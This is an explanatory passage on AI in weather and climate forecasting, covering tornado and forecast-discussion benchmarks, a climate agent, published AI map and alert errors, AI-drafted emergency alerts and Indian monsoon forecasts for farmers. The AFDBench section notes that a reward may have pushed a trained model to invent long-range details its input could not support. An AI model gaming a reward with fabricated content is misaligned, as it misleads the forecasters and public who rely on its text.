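All five models date from 2025 and much stronger ones have followed, so the percentages are probably out of date. The advantage of using tools over relying on training data should last longer, because training data can't include this morning's observations, although a better model may retain more information about past weather.

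### Tornado outlooks drawn from pictures

An agent can have good data and still be unable to calculate with it. *AgentCaster* (Chen, 2025) tested language models on part of the job of the US Storm Prediction Center, which issues the official tornado outlooks. The models drew areas on a map showing the chance of a tornado within 25 miles (40 km) of any point over 24 hours. For each day they could request any of 3,625 maps from a detailed physics-based forecast, plus up to 50 charts of how temperature, moisture and wind change with height. The maps and charts were images, so the models had to read colours and lines instead of running code on the numbers.

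The test covered 40 days in March and April 2025, with 522 tornado reports. Chen smoothed the reports into areas of risk and measured how well each forecast area matched:

score = area in both maps / area in either map

This measure is strict. Two squares of the same size that overlap by 30% score only about 18%, roughly the same as the official outlooks. Chen tested 12 model versions released between February and August 2025, and none reached 10%.

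| Forecaster | Score | Quiet days with a forecast risk, out of all days forecast | Average distance from the centre of the actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official outlooks | 18.31% | 11 of 40 | 182 km |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 8.51% | 15 of 39 | 358 km |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.79% | 16 of 40 | 405 km |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.54% | 15 of 30 | 449 km |
| o3 | 3.27% | 22 of 40 | 478 km |

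o3 forecast a tornado risk on all 22 of the quiet days among the 40 tested. Chen counts these false alarms as hallucinations. The word doesn't fit, because the official forecasters also gave false alarms on half of the quiet days. A 2% chance of a tornado is compatible with no tornado, and a forecaster who never gave a false alarm would miss many real outbreaks. The models did overforecast, though. Their highest risk level was too high on 59–90% of days, compared with 40% for the official outlooks. They also put the risk in the wrong place, which matters more to a county deciding whether to open its shelters.

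The gap between 18% and 8.5% depends heavily on three days. The score weights each day by its highest actual risk, so a day with a 30% risk counts 30 times as much as a quiet day. The three days with a 30% risk make up 44% of the total weight. On one of them, 14 March, the best model scored 9.45% and the official outlook 9.51%. The official forecasters could also consult other models and current observations, while the language models had a single run of one physics-based model.

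GPT-5's score fell steadily as Chen raised the amount of reasoning it did before answering. The extra reasoning may not have made its tornado forecasts worse, because the scores may not cover the same weather. GPT-5 produced a usable map on only 30 days at the highest setting, compared with 39 at the lowest. At every setting, it also requested fewer than one vertical chart every two days, although forecasters rely on these charts to judge whether a storm can rotate. Some of its errors could therefore come from using too little evidence rather than from misreading it.

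Chen designed the system to run every day on new forecasts, so researchers can repeat the test with current models and be sure that the answers weren't in the training data. They could also let the models run code on the underlying numbers. A sharp rise in scores would suggest that the main difficulty was reading the pictures.

### Text that looks like a forecaster's

Other researchers leave the forecasting to a weather model and use the language model only to explain the result. Forecasters at the 122 local offices of the US National Weather Service write "area forecast discussions", which explain the reasoning behind their forecasts. For *AFDBench*, Singh, Luitel and colleagues (2026) collected 7,732 of these discussions, written at 13 offices between January and April 2026. They paired each with a forecast from WeatherNext 2 and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from September 2024,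 to write a similar discussion from the forecast.

Singh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model. The model wrote four versions of each discussion, a program scored them, and the training made the model more likely to write the kind of text that scored well. The researchers then tested it on 1,033 discussions from Boston and from Morristown, Tennessee, two offices they had kept out of the training.

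| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use of professional vocabulary | 0.318 | 0.619 |
| Agreement with the forecast data | 0.881 | 0.940 |
| Share of the forecaster's numbers that also appear in the generated text | 14.05% | 13.73% |

The measure that rose from 0.881 to 0.940 averages three checks: whether the text contains a number close to the forecast temperature, whether it mentions the right wind direction, and whether it correctly describes the pressure as high or low. Any number within 3 °F of the forecast earns full marks on the temperature check, so a sentence about gusts of 50 mph passes if the forecast is 52 °F. The measure doesn't count false statements, so its rise doesn't show whether they became less common. A discussion could pass all three checks and still describe a thunderstorm that isn't in the data.

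The program that scored the drafts during training rewarded nearly the same three things that the test measured, so some improvement was to be expected. The temperature reward was already at its maximum when reinforcement learning began, which suggests that most of the gain came from small but real improvements in naming the wind direction and the type of pressure.

The reward may even have encouraged the model to invent things. It gave points for including a "long term" section, which in a real discussion covers the following days. But the model received a forecast for only a single six-hour step, so any specific temperature it gives for later in the week has no basis in its input. Singh and colleagues also blame the single time step for the low overlap in numbers, and they are probably right.

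One of their examples shows how hard it is to tell explanation from recall. For Louisville, Kentucky, both the generated text and the forecaster's discussion mention a "moisture-starved boundary". The input describes conditions at one place and time, which can't show a boundary between two air masses. Louisville isn't one of the two offices excluded from training, so the model may have learned the phrase from that discussion.

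Reinforcement learning therefore nearly doubled the professional vocabulary but did not change the overlap with the forecasters' numbers. This could make errors harder to notice, because an editor may read a fluent, correctly formatted draft less carefully than a clumsy one. Programs computed all the scores. Singh and colleagues call an evaluation by Weather Service forecasters the "gold standard", and they present their system as a way to produce drafts for a meteorologist to review. A larger current model given a full week of forecasts would probably do much better.

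### Climate reports and the check against physics

An error in a report about a future climate can go unnoticed for decades, so checks before publication matter more than for forecasts. *ClimAgent* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that divides an open-ended climate problem into steps, writes and runs code, and produces a report. It can use 30 databases and 150 specialised tools, and it searches thousands of papers for suitable equations. Before the agent runs the code, a language model reviews the plan for physical errors, such as a violation of a conservation law, and the agent revises the plan.

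The problems include predictions, questions of cause and effect, and policy advice, such as how to rebuild after a disaster. On problems from 2025, GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, scored 6.55 when it answered directly and 8.47 as part of ClimAgent. Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, scored 6.52 directly and 9.05 as part of ClimAgent. ClimAgent also beat four general research agents, so the climate tools and extra planning seem to help.

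The grader, however, was GPT-4o, which rated the reports for clear analysis, sound assumptions, practicality and discussion of bias. A well-organised report can do well on most of these even if its central number is wrong. Wang and colleagues also asked five PhD students in climate science and related fields to grade 100 of the reports. The students' average score was 8.94 and GPT-4o's was 8.89, but similar averages don't show that they agreed about individual reports. Two graders would have the same average if one gave two reports 10 and 8 and the other gave them 8 and 10.

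None of these checks is an independent test against physics. The language model that looks for physical errors may miss the same ones as the model that wrote the plan, and Wang and colleagues leave automated checks against physical laws to future work. For some policy problems, the agent skips the code and makes recommendations from existing knowledge. Readers of those reports must rely on what a language model learned in training or found in documents, even though other reports from the same system are based on calculations.

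When a language model describes a city's weather in 2080, specific numbers make the description easier to check. If the description includes 60% more rain in the worst storms from 2 °C of warming, a reader can compare that with the 14% expected from extra water vapour alone, as in the Storm Bernd experiment. A larger increase is possible, but the report would need to explain it and a physics-based simulation would need to support it. A vague phrase such as "unprecedented storms" gives the reader nothing to compare with a simulation. Planners could reasonably use a language model to write up a scenario that a climate model has produced, but if the language model also invents the weather, nobody has tested the physics.

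### Invented towns and a doubtful wind

The benchmarks measure errors under controlled conditions. In practice, someone also has to decide whether to publish the output, and three cases from 2026 show different ways that decision can go wrong.

In January 2026 a National Weather Service office posted a wind forecast map showing towns in Idaho that don't exist, including "Orangeotild" and "Whata Bod". The agency said a local office had used AI to make the background map. Staff missed the false names, which anyone living in the area could have spotted, and corrected the map only after it was public.

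It was also the easiest of the three to prevent. Ordinary mapping software takes place names from a database, as the agents in Zephyrus do, and there is little reason to generate a map of Idaho when accurate ones exist. If an office uses a generated background, a program can check every label against a list of real towns. Even if the winds on a mislabeled map are correct, residents who can't find their town can't use them and may doubt the rest of the map.

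In October, a county emergency manager published a graphic with an error that was harder to see. It showed where Hurricane Isaias might hit the Alabama coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of air that descends from high in some storms and brings a burst of very strong wind. According to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), the manager had made it with a chatbot to draw attention to the risk in the county. A meteorologist saw that it was wrong and called Laura Myers, who directs the Center for Advanced Public Safety at the University of Alabama. Myers told Bittle that the chatbot had produced what the manager wanted, but that the result was "not meteorologically accurate".

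The account is second-hand and doesn't identify the county or the chatbot, but it shows where the process failed. The manager knew what message the public needed but apparently couldn't judge whether the meteorology was right, and the person who could saw the graphic only after it was published. A call to the local forecast office beforehand would probably have been enough to catch the mistake.

Some of Isaias's most destructive winds struck west of its centre, on the side towards Alabama. Hudson (2026) reports in *Isaias and the mysterious sting jet* that this raised the question of whether a sting jet had caused them. Jamie Rhome, deputy director of the National Hurricane Center, stopped short of confirming it, according to Cedar News' *'sting jet' during Hurricane Isaias Confirmed by National Hurricane Center won't* (2026).

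Even if researchers eventually confirm a sting jet, that won't justify the graphic, because anyone who issues a warning map needs evidence at the time that the places marked on it are in danger. A chatbot trained on text about sting jets can draw one on any coast. Even if it sometimes draws one near the right place, people can't use its maps to decide where to send ambulances unless it does so more often than chance over many storms.

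In July 2026 a Chinese platform sent out automatically written messages about rainstorms without checking with forecasters, so no forecaster could have stopped a wrong message. In the Idaho and Alabama cases, by contrast, a person saw the output and chose to publish it.

Automatic messages are sometimes justified. Earthquake alerts go out automatically because people may have only seconds to take cover, and a program that copies the place, time and rainfall from an official warning into a fixed sentence adds almost no risk. The danger begins when a program sends messages about storms without an official warning, or describes a storm in words that go beyond the official forecast. People may then receive a warning that the weather service hasn't issued, and they have no good way to tell whether the program or the service is right. After a few false alarms, they may ignore warnings from both.

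We can't tell from these cases how often AI-generated weather messages are wrong, because nobody has counted the correct ones. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies don't permit staff to use generative AI, but that Myers and most other experts think its use is already widespread in state and local departments. If they're right, the bans may make errors harder to catch, because an employee who isn't supposed to use a chatbot is unlikely to ask a colleague to check its output.

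The known errors are probably the most visible. Any resident can recognise an invented town, and it took a meteorologist to spot a sting jet error, but a forecast of 45 mph that should have been 60 might go unnoticed. Absurd errors also do less harm, because people are less likely to act on them. Counting only the errors that reach the news would therefore misrepresent the risk. An agency could assess it better by having forecasters compare a random sample of its AI-assisted messages with the official forecasts each month. These errors are all unintentional, unlike the fakes on social media, such as the made-up state weather alerts described in Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026).

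### The case for AI drafts

A fair evaluation compares chatbots' writing with what people write, which is often poor. Bittle reports that emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information because they assume readers already have it. People also make factual errors. Bittle's article calls Isaias a Category 3 hurricane at landfall, although the Center's estimate that evening was Category 2.

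In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin give a sample alert from a fictional county where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. It mentions a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols". SIP means "shelter in place", or go indoors and stay there. Many people wouldn't know that and would have to work it out while a toxic gas spread towards them. At about 370 characters, the alert is also slightly too long for a standard phone alert in the United States.

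A language model is well suited to this kind of rewriting because the original already contains all the facts, and the model only has to put them in words that everyone understands. A plain version could begin by saying that toxic gas is leaking from a train, then tell people north of Highway 54 and west of Interstate 49 to go inside and not drive away. This task is much closer to Tomorrow.io's condensing of an existing forecast than to asking a chatbot where a sting jet will hit.

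Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings* describes an attempt to build such a drafting tool. The consultancy instructed a language model to include the source of the message, a description of the hazard, the places and people at risk, the time, and what to do. The model was meant to ask for any missing information. It also had to keep within the alert systems' limits of 90 or 360 characters for phone alerts and 1,800 for broadcast ones. Asking for missing information is the most valuable of these features, because a model that fills the gap itself could invent a road or a time. Length is less of a worry, since a simple program can reject drafts that are too long.

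Guidehouse is describing its own work, and a design isn't evidence that the alerts are better. To test that, researchers could have emergency managers write alerts based on real emergencies, with and without AI, and show them at random to members of the public. They could then measure how many people understand who is in danger and what to do, and how quickly. The test should also count factual errors, because a clear alert that names the wrong street could be worse than a confusing but accurate one.

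Language is another strong reason to use AI. *NOAA Bets on AI to Translate Weather Warnings* (Watts, 2026) reports that the National Weather Service is now using AI to translate US weather warnings, which have long gone out almost only in English. Watts runs a blog that opposes mainstream climate science, so the article isn't a reliable source on translation quality, but the lack of warnings in other languages is a real problem. A local office can't keep a translator for every language in its area on duty through the night, and a tornado warning in Vietnamese is useless if it arrives an hour late.

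Chatbots could go further and answer people's questions. Texas Connect's *AI to the rescue?* (2025) describes one that the University of Texas and the city of Austin are developing to give emergency guidance in many languages. At the University of North Carolina, Eva Zhao studies chatbots as a way to help different cultural groups prepare for a crisis (Lananna, *Can AI be used for crisis communication?*). An alert has to give everyone the same few sentences, but a chatbot could tell someone without a car where to find a bus. It would need live information to do that safely, because a chatbot relying only on its training data might direct people to a shelter that closed last year.

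The Texas researchers say people might trust the chatbot more than they trust a human. *Texas Connect* presents this as good news, but it is good only if the chatbot's answers are right, because people are more likely to act on a wrong answer if they trust it. In *Building trust in AI during crises*, Cheng describes research into how AI-generated messages affect public trust. Such studies can show whether people will follow an AI-written alert, but agencies also need to know whether people trust correct alerts more than incorrect ones.

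### Checking a draft when minutes matter

The most important instruction in the ammonia alert is not to evacuate. If a rewritten version dropped the word "not", people would leave their houses and walk or drive into the gas. A program that compared the places, times and numbers in the two versions would miss the error. Automatic checks can catch the kind of error on the Idaho map, but someone who understands the hazard still has to read the instructions before the alert goes out.

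Checking a text of 360 characters takes only seconds, so it should be possible in most emergencies. Checking a translation is much harder, because an emergency manager in Alabama who doesn't read Vietnamese can't see that a "not" is missing. A second system could translate the text back into English, which would reveal many such errors, though not those that both systems make. Weather terms are particularly difficult. In the United States, a tornado watch means that tornadoes are possible, and a warning means that one is happening or about to happen. A translation that uses the same word for both would leave people unsure whether to watch the weather or take shelter.

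Agencies can avoid much of this by preparing translations in advance. They already know most of the instructions they will need, such as to go indoors, move to higher ground or boil water. A language model could draft these in 20 languages, and native speakers and emergency experts could correct them without hurry. During an emergency, ordinary software would only have to insert the place and time. No one can prepare a sentence for every disaster, so an unusual event would still require a new draft. The manager would then have to weigh the risk of a translation error against the certainty that some people can't read the English.

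## Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers and the step from probability to decision

In the summer of 2025, India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent about 38 million farmers weekly text messages with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon rains would start in their area. Farmers without irrigation have to decide when to sow before they know when steady rain will begin. A dry spell may kill a crop sown after an early shower, but waiting too long shortens the growing season.

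Farmers previously had little information about when the monsoon would reach them. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) used to forecast its arrival in Kerala, in the far south, and then track its progress across the country, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states*. But the arrival date in Kerala has little correlation with the dates elsewhere (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026, *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*).

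### Choosing the models

A team led by the University of Chicago compared six AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on past monsoons, using Indian rain gauges as the reference (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026, *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*). They defined onset as the start of the first five-day wet spell that brings as much rain as such a spell normally does in that place. They ignored rain before the monsoon's usual arrival date in Kerala, because dry weather often follows such early rain.

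The monsoon starts only once a year, so 2019 to 2024, the years after most of the models' training data, provide six onsets for each place. Because AI models are fast enough to run on decades of past weather, the team added 1965 to 1978, before most of the training data begin. They started forecasts twice a week from May onwards, regardless of when the rains came, so that the test would count false alarms.

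Up to 15 days ahead, most models' errors in central India were about two days smaller than those of a forecast that gave the average historical date. From 16 to 30 days ahead, most were no better than that average. ECMWF's physics-based model did about as well as the best AI models, so cost and ease of use were stronger reasons to use AI than accuracy.

The team chose NeuralGCM, from Google, and AIFS, ECMWF's deterministic AI model. GenCast also did well but needed about 100 times as much computing as the other models, too much to test it on many more years. GraphCast was worse than the historical average at long range, FuXi forecast no monsoon onset in some summers, and FuXi-S2S had not been released.

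### Physics and learning in NeuralGCM

As a hybrid model, NeuralGCM adds two parts at each step:

change in the atmosphere = equations for large-scale flow + network's estimate of everything smaller

The model's dynamical core calculates how winds carry heat and moisture around the globe, as in any physics-based model. A neural network replaces the usual approximate formulas for clouds and rain, and works on one vertical column of air at a time.

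The core is differentiable, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would alter the forecast several steps later. Developers can therefore train the network while it runs inside the core, to improve the whole forecast and not just the clouds.

The version used in India learned to predict rainfall by training on NASA's IMERG satellite data, which have smaller biases over India than ERA5 does. The model also needs sea temperatures as input. The team had no live data in the right form, so it used historical averages. An unusually warm Pacific could therefore influence the forecast only through its effect on the starting state of the atmosphere.

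### Adding what farmers already know

NeuralGCM's own probabilities were overconfident. Aitken and colleagues compared them with a simple statistical model that uses only the historical onset dates and the fact that the rains haven't started yet. In one area at about 18 degrees north, the historical dates give a 9% chance that the rains start in the week after 26 June. If the rains haven't come by 26 June, the earlier dates are no longer possible, and the chance rises to 42%.

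This simple model beat NeuralGCM's raw probabilities, so a farmer who knew the local history and could see that the ground was dry would have done worse, on average, by relying on the raw AI forecast. Comparing the AI only with fixed historical dates would have hidden this, because those dates stay the same even when a farmer at the end of June can see that the rains did not start two weeks ago.

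The team combined the two sources with a regression that estimated the probability of onset in each of the first four weeks, or later. Its inputs were the historical probability and the wettest five days and driest ten days in each AI model's forecast. The regression gave more weight to a forecast wet spell at times of year when such spells usually mark the true onset. NeuralGCM produced 30 ensemble members, but the regression used only their average rainfall, so the probabilities came from how past onsets related to past forecasts, not from counting how many members predicted onset.

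The team tested the blend on 2000 to 2024, leaving out each year in turn. One week ahead, its Brier score was about 15% better than the simple model's. The advantage shrank with lead time but lasted for four weeks. These results may slightly overstate the blend's skill, because both AI models had trained on many of those years. For 1965 to 1978, the advantage was smaller and lasted three weeks. The blend's probabilities were well calibrated in both periods.

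### The 2025 season and its successor

The monsoon reached mainland India on 24 May 2025, eight days early. Five days later it stopped moving north for more than two weeks. Forecasts from AIFS and NeuralGCM that started on 20 May showed both the early rain in the south and the dry spell that followed.

The blended forecasts scored about 20% better than fixed historical dates that year. This margin was larger than in a normal year mostly because the historical dates did unusually badly, while the blend was about as accurate as usual. The team archived the forecasts publicly as they produced them, so nobody could improve them afterwards. This is good evidence that the system worked in an abnormal year. But one pause in the monsoon affected much of the country, so the result is closer to one successful forecast than to separate successes in every district.

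The messages gave farmers the probability of monsoon onset in the coming weeks. Precision Development (2025), which led the design of the messages, tested the wording with farmers over several rounds. The forecasts covered 28 areas, each about 200 km across. In seven of them, the rains had already met the agricultural definition of onset before the first message went out. Those messages came too late to help farmers, however accurate the model was, and the published accuracy scores leave these cases out.

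India continued with a different system in 2026. *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing* (Agri Times, 2026) reports that the government planned to use models from its own institutes. In May, the IMD launched a forecast that combines physics-based models with AI and gives probabilities every Wednesday for up to four weeks ahead. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) in 15 states and one union territory, according to *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026).

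Blocks are far smaller than the areas used in 2025, but the finer resolution doesn't necessarily make the forecasts more accurate. Outlook Business reports that the minister for earth sciences gave an error margin of around four days at the launch. That figure doesn't show how the error grows between one-week and four-week forecasts, or whether the probabilities are calibrated.

The 2026 season was a hard test for the forecasts. *When the rains miss Ashar* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth) reports that the IMD's separate forecast for Kerala gave 26 May, but the monsoon arrived on 4 June. *India's monsoon has hit a pause* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that the monsoon stalled again in June and rainfall in central India fell to 62% below normal. Comparing the Wednesday forecasts with that stall, block by block, would show much more about the new system than the margin announced before the season.

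### Whether farmers gained

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial of an earlier forecast that didn't use the AI blend. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, worked with five farmers in each of 250 villages in the state of Telangana. In May 2022 they offered some villages a forecast from the Potsdam Institute, issued about 40 days before monsoon onset. They offered insurance to a second group of villages and nothing to the rest.

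Farmers in the forecast villages ended up with expectations 26% closer to the actual onset date. Their response depended on what they had expected before. Those who had expected a late monsoon, and so a poor season, learned that it would come earlier than they thought. They farmed more land, planted more cash crops and raised their overall investment by 0.31 standard deviations. Those who had expected an early monsoon seemed to invest less, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

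Food consumption per person rose by 7% in the villages that received forecasts. The effect on farm profits was less clear. Farmers who invested more also harvested more, but their profits didn't rise, perhaps because floods hit many of the villages in July. The results for farmers who weren't flooded were closer to what Burlig and colleagues had expected.

The forecast was correct that year, so the trial measured the benefit of a correct forecast. Earlier tests suggest that it is right about 73% of the time, so a full estimate of its value would have to include the years when it is wrong. Aitken and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a flood forecast. If the forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood and none comes, a trial that season will measure only the cost of the precautions, no matter how many farmers take part.

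They propose measuring whether farmers change their decisions instead, which is easier than measuring income. But a changed decision shows a benefit only if the forecasts are calibrated and farmers understand them, because a confident, wrong forecast would also change decisions.

The evidence for the 2025 programme is weaker. Agri Times reports that 31–52% of farmers in telephone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar said they had adjusted their planting decisions. The surveys had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their plans anyway. Precision Development's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India* describes a study in Odisha that compared farmers who received text messages with farmers who received both texts and voice calls. Because both groups received forecasts, the study can measure the effect of adding calls but not the effect of the forecasts.

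Michael Kremer, an economist who worked on the programme and co-founded Precision Development, estimates that the programme probably earned farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. This is plausible mainly because the messages were cheap to send. The Innovation Commission, based at the University of Chicago, puts the cost at under half a cent per farmer. A $5 gain for one farmer in a thousand would cover that cost. This calculation leaves out the cost of developing the forecasts and, more importantly, any losses among farmers who sowed at the wrong time because of them.

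### When to act on a probability

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss L that would otherwise occur with probability p. Someone who does nothing loses p × L on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > C / L

If protection costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100, it is worth paying for when the probability of the loss is above 10%. If the forecast gives 5% when the true frequency is 15%, the user does nothing and loses 15 on average instead of paying 10.

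Farmers differ in how likely a dry spell must be before waiting to sow is worthwhile. Suppose rain has fallen and there is a 30% chance that a long dry spell will follow. For a farmer who would lose 10 by waiting and 100 if the crop failed, waiting is worthwhile above 10%. A neighbour with drought-tolerant seed would also lose 10 by waiting but only 25 in a dry spell, which raises the threshold to 40%. The first farmer should therefore wait and the neighbour should sow, but if they were told only that the true onset had not yet come, both would wait. Aitken and colleagues prove that if forecasts are calibrated, no farmer does worse on average with the probability than with a yes-or-no message made from it.

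A threshold based only on money can also be wrong. A family that would go hungry if the crop failed has good reason to take precautions at a lower probability than C / L.

Average scores can be misleading here because an error in the probability harms the user only if it changes the decision. The table compares two errors. The first score is the square of the difference between the forecast and true probabilities, which is the amount each error adds to the expected Brier score. The other columns show the extra cost to two users who would each lose 100.

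| Forecast | True frequency | Added to Brier score | Extra cost if precaution costs 10 | Extra cost if precaution costs 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.01 | 5 | 0 |
| 60% | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 15 |

The second error is nine times as bad by the Brier score, but it doesn't affect the user with the cheap precaution, who would act at either 60% or 90%. That user should prefer a model that is accurate around 10%, even if its overall score is worse. A ministry that sends one forecast to millions of people with different thresholds needs the forecast to be calibrated across the whole range of probabilities.

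In *Operational benchmarking of AI and NWP models for false monsoon onset prediction*, Gupta, Aitken and colleagues (2026) tested AI and physics-based models on early rains followed by a dry spell, the situation in the sowing example, and found them overconfident at higher probabilities. This error would most harm farmers with high thresholds, such as the one with drought-tolerant seed, because they would wait too often. Past forecasts can be used to correct this kind of error, as they were in the blend for onset.

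Calibration near the threshold isn't enough. Suppose the loss occurs 12% of the time and the forecast is always 12%. The user with a 10% threshold takes the precaution every time and pays 10. If a better model correctly gives 2% on four days out of five and 52% on the fifth, the user acts only on the fifth day, and the average cost falls to 3.6.

A single generated scenario can't supply p, because a realistic map of a three-week dry spell in June looks the same whether the spell has a 2% or a 40% chance. The farmer with the 10% threshold should do opposite things in those two cases. A scenario can still help with the other half of the rule, since a water manager could use it to estimate how much a dry spell would cost and which precautions would reduce the damage.

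Very cheap precautions are a partial exception. If checking a pump costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100,000, the check is worthwhile when the probability of the event is above one in 10,000. The manager needs good reason to think the probability is above that threshold, but not a precise figure. Records of similar events in the region might provide that reason, but a scenario's being physically possible doesn't.

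### Who gets the better forecasts

*The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is more likely to widen the gap between rich and poor countries than to narrow it, despite the promise of a programme that reaches 38 million farmers for half a cent each. One reason is the training data. Where there are few observations, ERA5 depends more heavily on its physics-based model. In the Amazon, for example, ERA5 uses fixed land-use maps, so it misses the effects of deforestation. AI models that repeat such errors score better on benchmarks based on ERA5.

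Their second concern is computing. Public supercomputers are concentrated in the Global North and East Asia, and only 32 countries have the very large data centres that cloud-based AI needs. Countries without them may have to rely on models that were built for other people's priorities and that they can't retrain or check.

The third concern is how forecasts are evaluated and what results people get. Mozaffari and colleagues cite a finding that seven-day temperature forecasts in rich countries are better than one-day forecasts in poor ones. That gap predates AI. They also cite a comparison in which AIFS improved on HRES more in wealthy and densely populated regions, so AI doesn't automatically close the gap.

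Mozaffari and colleagues are less convincing when they write that training favours well-observed regions because those regions dominate the global loss function. ERA5 covers the whole globe, so for a model trained on it, an error over Chad can count as much as an error over an equal area of France. The problem is that ERA5's values for Chad are more likely to be wrong. The argument applies better to models that learn directly from weather stations, which are much denser in rich countries.

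The Indian programme shows how much forecasts that need little computing power can offset these disadvantages. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of its leaders, says that trained AI models can run 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones, even on a laptop (Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, 2025). The team could therefore test models on decades of Indian weather and correct them with Indian rain-gauge data, without training a model of their own. They gave farmers local forecasts weeks ahead, which no public service had done before.

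The relative gap in forecast error between rich and poor countries can also widen while forecasts improve in both. If a typical temperature error falls from 2 to 1.5 °C in a rich country and from 4 to 3.6 °C in a poor one, the rich country gains more, but farmers in the poor one still get a better forecast than before. The fair comparison for those farmers is with the forecast they would otherwise get.

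India is an unusually favourable case. It has rainfall records back to 1901, a fixed network of 1,380 stations that supplied the test data, and research institutes that could take over in 2026. Even so, the 2025 programme depended on Google and ECMWF for its models and on American and European centres for the starting state of each forecast. Any of them could have stopped the programme by restricting access.

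Aitken and colleagues found that the blend lost little accuracy when they gave its historical part fewer years of rain data, which is encouraging for regions such as East Africa. But they still had India's full records to check the result against. A country with few rain gauges can run the same models just as cheaply, but will find it much harder to check whether events forecast at 10% happen there about 10% of the time. Extra gauges, and people to maintain them, may help its farmers more than another improvement in the global model.
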